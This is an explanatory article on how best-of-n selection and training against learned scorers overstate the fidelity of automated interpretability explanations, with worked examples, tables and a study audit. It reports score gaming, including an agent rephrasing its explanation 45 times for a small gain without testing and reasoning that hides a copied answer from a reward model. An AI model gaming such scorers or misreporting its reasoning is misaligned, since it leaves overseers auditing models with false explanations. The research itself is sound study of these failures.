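# Overoptimization when selecting model explanations with a learned scorer

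## How explanations are generated, scored and selected

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside other models. A single description is often poor, so many methods generate several, score each with another model and keep the one that scores highest. Overoptimization occurs when selecting or training for a high score goes so far that the score keeps rising while the descriptions stop getting more accurate or become less accurate.

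### What the explanations are about

The smallest thing researchers explain is a neuron. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define it as one of the intermediate dimensions in a feed-forward layer, a part of the network that transforms the representation of each token (a word or piece of a word). A neuron's activation is its value at a given token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore also explain features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. An explanation of a neuron or feature is typically a phrase such as "legal clauses".

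In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, but a little over 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

An explanation can also cover a whole activation vector, the list of numbers a model holds at one token in one layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to turn this vector into text and another to turn the text back into a vector. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the better the text scores.

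An explanation can also be of a model's answer. A model that solves a mathematics problem can write out its reasoning as it works, and people read that reasoning as an account of how it reached the answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studies this case. The score there comes from a reward model, a model trained on preference data to rate whole responses.

The explainer is the model that writes the candidate explanations. The scorer is the learned model, or a procedure built on one, that gives each candidate a score used to rank it. When the explanation is a model's written reasoning, the explainer is the same model whose answer needs explaining.

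### One selection, step by step

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) explained every feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One of their examples is neuron L31/N8883.

Choi and colleagues first ran a large body of chat and web text through the model and kept the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly. For this neuron, the excerpts look unrelated. They include an English notice to shareholders in capitals, a Russian reply about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence on dark matter. The explainer then received 10 to 20 such excerpts, with the high-activation tokens marked, and wrote a description. The researchers repeated this with different excerpts and a different worked example in the prompt so that the descriptions would vary.

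For scoring, they used a separate part of the text collection that the explainer had not received. They took the 20 excerpts with the highest activations there and added 5 random ones. Their scorer is a simulator that uses a description and an excerpt to predict the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations across the 25 excerpts. They included the random excerpts to penalise broad descriptions, which lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

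The five descriptions they sampled for L31/N8883, shortened here, came out as follows.

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and the Russian "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

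The winning explanation accounts for the seemingly unrelated examples. The shareholder notice contains the word "ABLE", the bug report "NOTABUG", the Italian sentence "stabilito" and the Russian reply "наборов". These words all contain the letters "ab" (in Russian, the Cyrillic counterpart "аб"), though the texts have no topic in common.

A description picked at random from the five would have scored 0.25 on average, with a four-in-five chance of scoring 0.28 or less. Taking the best of several samples helps most in a case like this. If each sample has a chance p of being good, the chance that at least one of n samples is good is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in five, that chance is 67 percent for five samples and more than 99 percent for 25, the number Choi and colleagues used for their published database. These figures only illustrate how the chance grows with n, because one neuron is too little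 data to estimate p. Once the pool almost certainly contains a good description, further samples mostly add others of similar quality, and small errors in the score begin to determine which one is selected.

### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

The figure of 0.86 is a score, but someone auditing a model wants fidelity, which is how well the explanation matches what the explained model does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. "Mentions of stability, reliability or quality" is a tidy concept that one might expect a language model to have, and it reads better than a list of word fragments, but it barely predicts the neuron's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge might mistake a plausible explanation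 of a reoffending prediction for the model's actual reasoning.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that accompanies each answer with a heat-map of the input, supposedly marking the words that mattered. The heat-map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the better-looking heat-maps and so make better decisions, although no heat-map has anything to do with how the model reached its answer. A scorer that measures how well users perform would score this system highly.

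Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as all or nothing, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and will fail on some input. Measuring the degree of faithfulness is hard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, that the available tests are proxies resting on different assumptions, and that their results can vary with the task and the model. A fidelity check, meaning a measurement of fidelity that was not used in the selection, is therefore also imperfect. It is still useful because the explanations were not selected for scoring well on it, which could have favored those that benefit from its errors.

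### Why the highest score overstates

Sampling n candidates and keeping the one the scorer ranks highest is generally called best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, treat it as a way of choosing chatbot responses. They note that with a learned scorer and a large n, it picks responses that score high but are poor.

Random error in the scores causes part of the problem. Suppose three explanations are equally faithful, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the three exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average, because choosing the highest score means choosing the most positive error. This average excess grows with the number of candidates.

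Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect on prompts. They let language models rewrite their own instructions, kept a rewrite whenever it beat the current version on a small set of selection items, and then tested the rewrites they kept on 600 items not used for selection. The final score overstated accuracy on the unused items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Those loops ran for many rounds on the same items, so the sizes do not carry over to a single choice among descriptions of a neuron, but using more scoring examples reduces this kind of error there too.

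Scoring on more excerpts does not reduce systematic error. If a simulator makes unduly good predictions from any description that quotes word fragments, it will do so whether it is tested on 25 excerpts or 25,000. A candidate that scores high because of such an error, rather than fidelity, is called a gaming explanation. The term does not imply intent, since the explainer may have produced the text by chance. Sampling more candidates (a larger n) makes a gaming explanation more likely to appear, and its inflated score then makes it more likely to be selected.

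### Three failures that look alike

A selected explanation may perform poorly in use for any of three reasons, and its selection score looks equally good in each case.

*Overfitting to the scoring examples.* The description happens to suit the particular excerpts used for scoring. For example, one of many candidates for L31/N8883 might win because it lists a fragment that appears in several of those 25 excerpts but seldom matters elsewhere. This can happen even if the explainer never received the excerpts, because choosing the highest-scoring candidate is enough to cause it. Rescoring the winner on fresh excerpts reveals the problem. When Choi and colleagues did this for 100 neurons, using a third, unused part of their text, the scores differed by only 0.04 on average, so this failure was small with 25 candidates.

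*Error in the scorer.* The simulator can predict wrongly, or predict correctly for reasons that no reader of the description could follow. Choi and colleagues trained their simulator on pairs of descriptions and activations, and they warn that it can pick up uninterpretable patterns linking the two. Feldhus and Kopf raise the same doubt about simulator scores in general, since a high score may reflect either a good description or only the simulator's skill at matching patterns. Testing on fresh excerpts doesn't reveal this error, because the same simulator would make the same mistake on them, so the 0.04 doesn't rule it out. Detecting it requires a different scorer or a test that doesn't use one.

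Even with an error-free simulator, the score measures only the behaviour its designers chose to test, not the explanation's overall fidelity to the neuron. Choi and colleagues scored mostly on excerpts with the highest activations, so a description can score very well and still miss what the neuron does at moderate levels. OpenAI's method scored explanations on what a neuron responds to and left out its effects on the rest of the network. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences, and the explanation "full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

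The mismatch is wider for written reasoning. The reward model in Ferreira and colleagues' study receives only the prompt and the response, not the computation behind them. If the prompt contains a worked solution and an instruction not to use it, a response that copied the answer without saying so can look just like an honest one. More preference data would not let a reward model distinguish the two, because the information is missing from its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise point out that their reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In practice, their texts are readable and mostly on topic, but they include false details.

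Each problem has a different remedy. More scoring text reduces overfitting, and a better scorer reduces scorer error. A wrong target requires measuring something else, because extra excerpts would only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

### Selecting with a score and training on it

The same score can be used to choose among finished explanations or to train the explainer. Ferreira and colleagues do both. In one experiment, they keep the highest-scoring of up to 16 responses. In another, they sample ten responses and train the model to prefer the highest-ranked over the lowest-ranked.

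Best-of-n selection can make a particular explanation at most n times more likely, a limit that training does not have. Selection can only return a text that appears among the n samples, and a text that the explainer writes with probability q appears there with probability at most n times q. A gaming explanation that turns up once in 10,000 samples therefore has at most a 1 in 400 chance of winning a best-of-25 selection. The limit gives little protection when gaming explanations are already fairly common. If they make up 4 percent of what the explainer writes, and each one outscores every faithful candidate, best-of-25 returns one 64 percent of the time.

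Reinforcement learning samples outputs, scores them, makes the high-scoring ones more probable, and then repeats the process with the updated model. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how this affects any trait of the outputs, whether or not the reward refers to it. For a trait that can be read off the output itself, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the ratio of the output's probability after an update to its probability before. A trait that tends to accompany reward therefore becomes more common. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible outputs for each, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward function fixed and varied how common the trait was at the start and how it was associated with quality. The trait became more common where the association was positive and less common where it was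 negative.

In their model, a trait that appears in no output cannot become more common, so training too depends on what the explainer can already write. But the trait can be very rare at first. If each update raised the odds of that one-in-10,000 gaming explanation by 2 percent, the odds would grow about 20,000-fold after 500 updates, and the explainer would write it two times out of three. Real growth would be less steady, but 500 updates is a realistic number. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains its baseline for 500 iterations, and the scorer compares sampled explanations in groups of eight. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the explainer's output distribution has moved from where it began. They credit this penalty and a suitable starting point with keeping the text interpretable.

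Some pipelines combine fine-tuning with best-of-n selection. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an explainer on the winners of one round of selection, then ran best-of-25 on its output. The explainer was therefore trained to imitate any winners that had gamed the scorer.

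## What each kind of scorer rewards besides fidelity

Each kind of scorer takes different inputs and misses different mistakes, so the unfaithful explanations that score well with it have a recognisable form. Someone who knows which mistakes a scorer misses can choose a fidelity check that catches them.

### Simulation and the word "stop"

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's study of GPT-2, introduced simulation scoring and used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, so it is 1 when the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 when they are unrelated.

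In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out that most neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also used top-and-random sampling, which scores explanations on a mix of strongly activating and random texts. Choi and colleagues later used a similar mix with their fine-tuned simulator. The mix saves money, but it penalizes overly broad explanations too little.

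EleutherAI, a research group that builds open-source interpretability tools, illustrates this with a feature that activates on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". OpenAI's researchers had already found a real example, a "don't stop" neuron. Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering it and with first noticing that the explanations were too broad. The table below gives invented activations for ten tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the predictions a careful simulator would make from two imperfect explanations.

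| Token | True activation | Prediction from "the word 'stop'" | Prediction from "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" in "don't stop now" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "stop" in "please don't stop" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "stop" in "it won't stop" | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| "stop" in "the bus stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Six other words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the explanation predicts. The broad explanation has a precision of 0.75, because it wrongly predicts an activation for the bus stop, and a recall of 1. The narrow one has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, because it misses "won't stop". The broad explanation scores slightly higher on correlation, but the order depends on which texts are in the sample.

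| Scoring text | Correlation, broad | Correlation, narrow |
|---|---|---|
| The ten tokens above | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| The same without "bus stop" | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| A large sample of ordinary text | 0.32 | 0.82 |

The last row assumes that one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't", and that two-thirds of those follow "don't". When almost all tokens are inactive and the predictions are all-or-nothing, correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall. The broad explanation's precision in this row is 0.1, so its correlation falls to 0.32.

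Small scoring samples usually resemble the middle row. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* for a sample of five top-activating and five random texts. If one random text in 1,000 contains "stop" in some other context, the chance that any of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. The rest of the time, the broad explanation and the exact one tie at a perfect score. Sampling more candidate explanations can't break this tie in favor of the exact one, because the scoring texts contain no evidence about the difference.

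Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring measures for this weakness. They took the correct labels for a concept, added random false positives until the concept covered about twice as many inputs, and checked whether the score dropped. When they drew inputs uniformly, the correlation score dropped for 99.9 percent of neurons. When they drew half the inputs from the top activations (top-and-random sampling), it dropped for only 60 percent. A better simulator would not fix this, because the test used known labels instead of a simulator's predictions and the problem comes from the sampling. On neurons whose function they knew, they also measured how well each score separated correct explanations from incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation reached 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling.

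### An audit of high-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the highest-scoring GPT-2 explanations. They counted roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8, drew 300 of these at random, and tested them in two ways.

In one observational test, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each into a sentence, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. Precision averaged 0.64, so the neuron stayed inactive in about a third of the cases that fitted its explanation. Recall averaged 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the cases that activated the neuron. For example, a neuron with the explanation "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but not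 on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries.

The recall test was somewhat harsh, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while the explanations came from the strongest activations. Within this group, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, which combines precision and recall, and this is more troubling for anyone who selects by score. All 300 explanations scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. They also described different neurons, whereas best-of-n compares explanations of the same one. Still, best-of-n often has to choose among high-scoring candidates, and the score was no use for separating good from bad among these high-scoring explanations.

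In the other test, which was causal, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activations of chosen neurons with their values from a prompt about the year 2000, and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. They chose neurons whose explanations mentioned the relevant concept, starting with the highest-scoring explanations. On most tasks, these neurons affected the answer about as much as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept had a much larger effect, so the explanations had failed to identify the neurons that mattered. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the behavior, and they suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit to explain.

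That result dates from 2023, and both the explainer and the explained model are now old. Oikarinen and colleagues later traced part of it, the combination of high simulation scores and low F1, to top-and-random sampling. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoder features are easier to explain than neurons and score significantly higher, even when the comparison counts only the most active neurons at each token. Later tests on the output side also found that the causal effects are not always weak.

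### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier. A sparse autoencoder feature is zero almost everywhere, so knowing when it is active matters more than predicting its exact strength. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and several texts and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the texts are marked, and the model decides whether these are the activating tokens. Both methods score the explanation by the model's accuracy. EleutherAI distributes the method in its Delphi software library.

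Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs $588 with detection, $676 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the less expensive form of simulation. The same budget can therefore score several times as many candidate explanations with detection or fuzzing as with simulation. Choosing the highest-scoring explanation from a larger pool also selects more strongly for explanations that benefit from the scorer's errors.

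Detection draws its activating texts from the whole range of activation strengths, which removes the bias towards the strongest ones. But its non-activating texts are chosen at random and seldom contain "stop", so in the example, "the word 'stop'" would classify nearly every text correctly. The narrow explanation would miss a third of the activating texts, for a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts) of about 0.83. Detection can also reward an explanation that fails to identify the token that activates the feature. For example, "encouragement to keep going" might still pick out many of the activating texts.

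Fuzzing would catch that mistake, but it misses the opposite one. As Paulo and colleagues note, an explanation that names the right tokens and ignores their context can still score high. In the version EleutherAI described in 2024, the wrongly marked examples were activating texts with the marks placed on random other tokens. A marked "stop" in "bus stop" would hardly ever appear, so the test would rarely penalize the broad explanation. EleutherAI also found on inspection that the scorer did badly on the wrongly marked examples, even though random marks should have been easy to spot.

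One remedy is to have a model write new texts from the explanation and see whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI tried this and found that many explanations did not produce activating texts, possibly because they left out necessary context or because the writing model was weak. This test favors explanations that are too narrow. If the explanation is "'stop' after 'don't'", every sentence written from it would activate the feature, and the test would not reveal that the feature also responds to "stop" after "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias in generation-based scores generally. The bias makes generation a good fidelity check on an explanation chosen by detection, because an explanation that benefits from the leniency of one test is likely to fail the other.

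Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations described the activations in particular texts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These correlations support all three methods as rough guides. The ratings are weaker evidence about broad explanations, because a person who reads only "don't stop" could reasonably give the explanation "the word 'stop'" full marks.

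### What activates a feature and what it does

Simulation, detection and fuzzing test only whether an explanation predicts a feature's activity, and the texts that activate a feature may not show how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates on text about bidding and competition and makes words such as "war" more likely, as in "bidding war". Someone who looked only at the activating texts would describe bidding and miss the feature's effect on the output.

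In ablation scoring, Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions changed. But this only tests whether the simulated activations are close enough to the true ones to have a similar effect. An explanation that predicts activations perfectly would get a perfect score even if it didn't mention the neuron's effect on the output.

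Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the input and output sides separately. For the input side, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the explanation passed if the first group produced higher activations. For the output side, they amplified the feature while the model being explained wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the explanation, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

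Among the explanations they tested were those that Choi and colleagues had selected by simulation score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| How the explanation was made | Input test passed | Output test passed |
|---|---|---|
| From activating texts, selected by simulation score | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| From activating texts, simpler pipeline without selection | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| From the tokens the neuron promotes | 71.2% | 45.8% |

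The selected explanations were the best on the input test but only a little better than guessing on the output test. The two pipelines based on activating texts differ in more than selection, so the 4-point gain on the input test can't be attributed to selection alone. Still, the results show how optimizing for the input test could raise that score while barely changing the output score. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave good results on both tests.

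For sparse autoencoder features from Llama-3.1 8B's residual stream (the running representation that each layer adds to), explanations written from activating texts passed the output test 71.8 percent of the time. This was far above guessing and better than the 64.2 percent for explanations written from promoted tokens. Explanations can therefore capture causal effects for at least some kinds of feature, in contrast to what Huang and colleagues found for GPT-2 neurons.

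Paulo and colleagues report a slight negative correlation between fuzzing scores and a score based on interventions: features that are hard to describe by their inputs tend to be easier to describe by their effects. Because they wrote separate explanations for the two scores, the result does not show that selecting for fuzzing makes an explanation worse at describing effects. But when a feature is hard to describe by its inputs, every candidate written from activating texts may be poor, and a larger n only selects the best description of its inputs when a description of its effects is needed.

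### Experts who scored lower than the pipeline

In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of explanations for 27 features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The first was Delphi's standard pipeline. The second was an agent that could write test sentences, amplify a feature, and score and revise its own explanations. The third was a group of interpretability researchers, who tested prompts and amplified features by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and also did the evaluation.

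They built the agent because Delphi's explanations often failed. They checked 50 by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven did not capture the right range of activating texts, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. Yet the agent did not improve the scores, and the experts scored much worse.

| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
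|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The post's summary compares the human experts' 58 percent with the automated methods' 82 and 84 percent, but the 58 percent is for detection alone. The experts' average score was 14 to 16 points lower than the automated methods' averages.

The experts may have written worse explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the human explanations to be better, but on only 27 features and by criteria they had set themselves and asked the experts to meet. An expert who tests many prompts can also settle on an over-complicated theory. One human explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5 percent on detection, which is worse than guessing. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that it held up in manual testing, but a wrong explanation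 would also be expected to score that low.

The other reading is that the scorer could not use what the experts had found. One feature responds to "so far", and the expert's explanation also covered "thus far" and "to date". It scored 59 percent on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent. Missing information can't account for this, since the expert's explanation included the phrase that Delphi's relied on. Either the additional cases caused many false alarms, which seems unlikely with such uncommon phrases, or the scorer applied the longer explanation badly. For another feature, the expert's explanation was that it anticipates a next word related to applications. This scored 55 percent, while Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5 percent. If the expert was right, the test penalised a correct explanation because it measures how well an explanation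 describes the inputs.

The embedding column also fits this reading. An embedding score uses a separate model to turn the explanation and the texts into vectors, and checks whether the activating texts lie closer to the explanation than the other texts do. It doesn't require a model to apply a rule with qualifications, and the experts came within 2 points of the others. But this is weak evidence, because embedding scores may be too coarse to separate good explanations from bad ones. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, they had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings.

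Human explanations do not always score low. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones, and Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from large models scored about the same as a human's. The low scores here are probably due in part to the instructions, because Parkhamchuk and Payne asked for edge cases, weak activations and effects on the output, and detection and fuzzing give little credit for these. Both readings may be right for different features. But the "so far" case is hard to explain without a fault in the scorer, and that case alone shows that a low score does not prove an explanation is poor.

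Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many features have no clean one-sentence description, and they treat the experts' scores as weak evidence for this. The experts' scores do not establish it, since people can fall short of a ceiling for many reasons. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation, a form of best-of-n, beat both Delphi and the agent, which suggests that neither had reached a ceiling. The script did this without investigating the features more deeply. The agent also began to pursue the score without further investigation. On one feature, it rephrased its explanation 45 times trying to gain 2 percentage points, without running another test. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that every approach they tried moved towards gaming the score.

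### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation of a model's answer can be scored by how often a simulator, given the question and the explanation, correctly predicts that answer. The easiest way to score well is to state the answer. "The answer is exhaustion" lets the simulator predict "exhaustion" every time, regardless of why the model chose it.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) correct for leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They count an explanation as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. They then measure how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy over the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking examples. The adjusted score is the average of the two improvements, with equal weight on each group regardless of its size.

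Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak, and that these raise the simulator's accuracy from 80 to 100 percent. The other 10 are misleading and lower its accuracy from 60 to 40 percent. The simulator's overall accuracy with the explanations is 94 percent, but the adjusted score is zero.

Something similar happened in their experiments on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They compared explanations from four kinds of model with explanations written by humans. Simulator accuracy was highest, at 92.3 percent, for a model that wrote its explanation after choosing its answer, but that model's adjusted score was −1.3 points, with a margin of error of 4. Human explanations had a lower accuracy, 90.1 percent, and the highest adjusted score, 14.7. Selecting by raw accuracy would have picked explanations that gave no measurable help once the leak was taken into account.

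A good explanation can leak, because a good reason often makes the conclusion obvious. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA leak, as do about 97 percent of those for a second data set on whether one sentence follows from another. But such high rates make the correction less reliable, as *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out. If 97 percent of explanations leak, half of the adjusted score depends on the remaining 3 percent.

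Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that helped the simulator, with a penalty for leaking. For the model whose accuracy was 92.3 percent, one training method reduced the share of explanations that leaked from 86 to 75 percent. Accuracy fell to 87.7 percent, and the adjusted score rose to 3.1. Only one of the four changes in adjusted score that they report for this method was statistically significant, so the penalty's benefit remains uncertain.

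Stronger simulators may not need the explanation at all. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the test to make the classifier wrong on half the examples, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several data sets, which requires reproducing at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed the scores only a little. On one set of professions, two explanation methods had exactly the same average score, although one described the class "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" and the other listed words such as "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class.

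Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class 0" stops the simulator from solving the task directly, but it brings back leakage. Poché and colleagues added a dummy method that explained each class only by giving its name. This revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier worked, and it beat every real explanation method they tested. They recommend including a dummy like this in any such comparison. The equivalent in best-of-n selection is a candidate that only restates the answer. If that candidate wins, the scorer is rewarding leakage.

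### Judging the text alone

The simplest scorer is a language model that reads an explanation and rates how good it is. If it has no access to activations or to the model's behavior on other inputs, it can rate only how plausible the explanation sounds, so among unfaithful explanations it ranks the most plausible one highest. For neuron L31/N8883, that could well be the explanation about stability, reliability or quality.

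Scoring explanations by their similarity to human-written ones has the same weakness. Hase and colleagues describe a case in which the correct answer is A but the model chooses B. An explanation that argues for A gets a higher similarity score, although a faithful explanation would have to account for B. In their experiments, a standard similarity measure that counts shared phrases had no correlation with the adjusted score.

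They also collected 902 ratings from crowd workers, who judged explanations on a five-point scale. The ratings did not track whether an explanation helped the simulator. The best predictor of a rating was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone, so people preferred explanations that leaked the answer. A language-model judge may behave differently from these human raters, but one trained to reproduce such ratings would learn the same preference. Preference reward models that score written reasoning are trained on much the same kind of judgements, made by humans or models.

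## Predicting how the gap between score and fidelity grows with n

The harm from a scorer's mistakes depends on n, the number of candidates it ranks. If the mistakes are random noise, the gap between score and fidelity widens slowly with n, and fidelity keeps rising. Fidelity falls only when the highest-scoring candidates are less faithful than those just below them, and a very small share of bad candidates can cause this.

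### When the error is random noise

Suppose that the scores of the candidates for one feature follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), that their fidelity does too, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. A candidate with score s then has an expected fidelity of r·s. Let m(n) be the average value of the highest of n independent standard normal draws. The winner's score averages m(n), its fidelity averages r·m(n), and the gap is (1 − r)·m(n). For r = 0.7, in standard deviations:

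| n | Winner's score, m(n) | Winner's fidelity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.64 | 0.70 |

For large n, m(n) grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so each further gain of the same size takes more samples. Going from 4 to 16 candidates adds 0.74 to the winner's average score, while going from 64 to 256 adds only 0.48. The approximation has the right shape but is too high. At n = 64 it gives 2.88, while the true average is 2.34.

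In this model, the gap keeps widening as n grows, but fidelity never falls, provided r is positive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same result for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If the score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, and the true reward is normal too, then the expected true reward rises linearly with the score. In their experiments the true reward rose and then fell, so they concluded that this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

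A widening gap alone is therefore no reason to sample fewer candidates. In this model, multiplying every score by r would close the gap, but the same candidate would still be selected, with the same fidelity. The gap is useful for deciding how far to discount the winning score, but whether to raise n depends on whether fidelity is still rising.

### A small share of gaming explanations

Now suppose that 1 percent of the explainer's outputs are gaming explanations, which outscore all others. At least one appears among n candidates with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, in which case one wins. Suppose also that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a gaming explanation has fidelity 0.10 and the best of n ordinary ones averages 0.50 + 0.08·m(n). These invented values illustrate how the two effects combine.

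| n | Chance that a gaming explanation wins | Fidelity if none appears | Expected fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Expected fidelity peaks at 0.57 when n is 8. It falls to 0.53 at n = 25, the number Choi and colleagues used for their neuron descriptions, and to 0.48 at n = 40, which is worse than picking a candidate at random. The winning score keeps rising as n grows, so the scores alone don't reveal the drop in fidelity. At n = 64, the average combines two distinct groups of winners, about half with a fidelity near 0.69 and the rest with 0.10.

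A scorer can be accurate on average and still allow this. If it overrates each gaming explanation by 0.8 and scores everything else perfectly, its root-mean-square error over all candidates is only 0.08. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that, for a root-mean-square error of ε, best-of-n in some cases falls short of the best available policy by at least about 0.17·ε·√n. The proof uses an output with a probability of at least 3/n, which n samples include more than 95 percent of the time. A low average error does not rule out errors concentrated where they do the most damage, although real scorers need not have them.

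Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that covers both the noise model and the mixture. Let Q(u) be the average fidelity of candidates at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) is the average for candidates that outscore 99 percent of the others. The winner of n lies at quantile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which gives

expected fidelity = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

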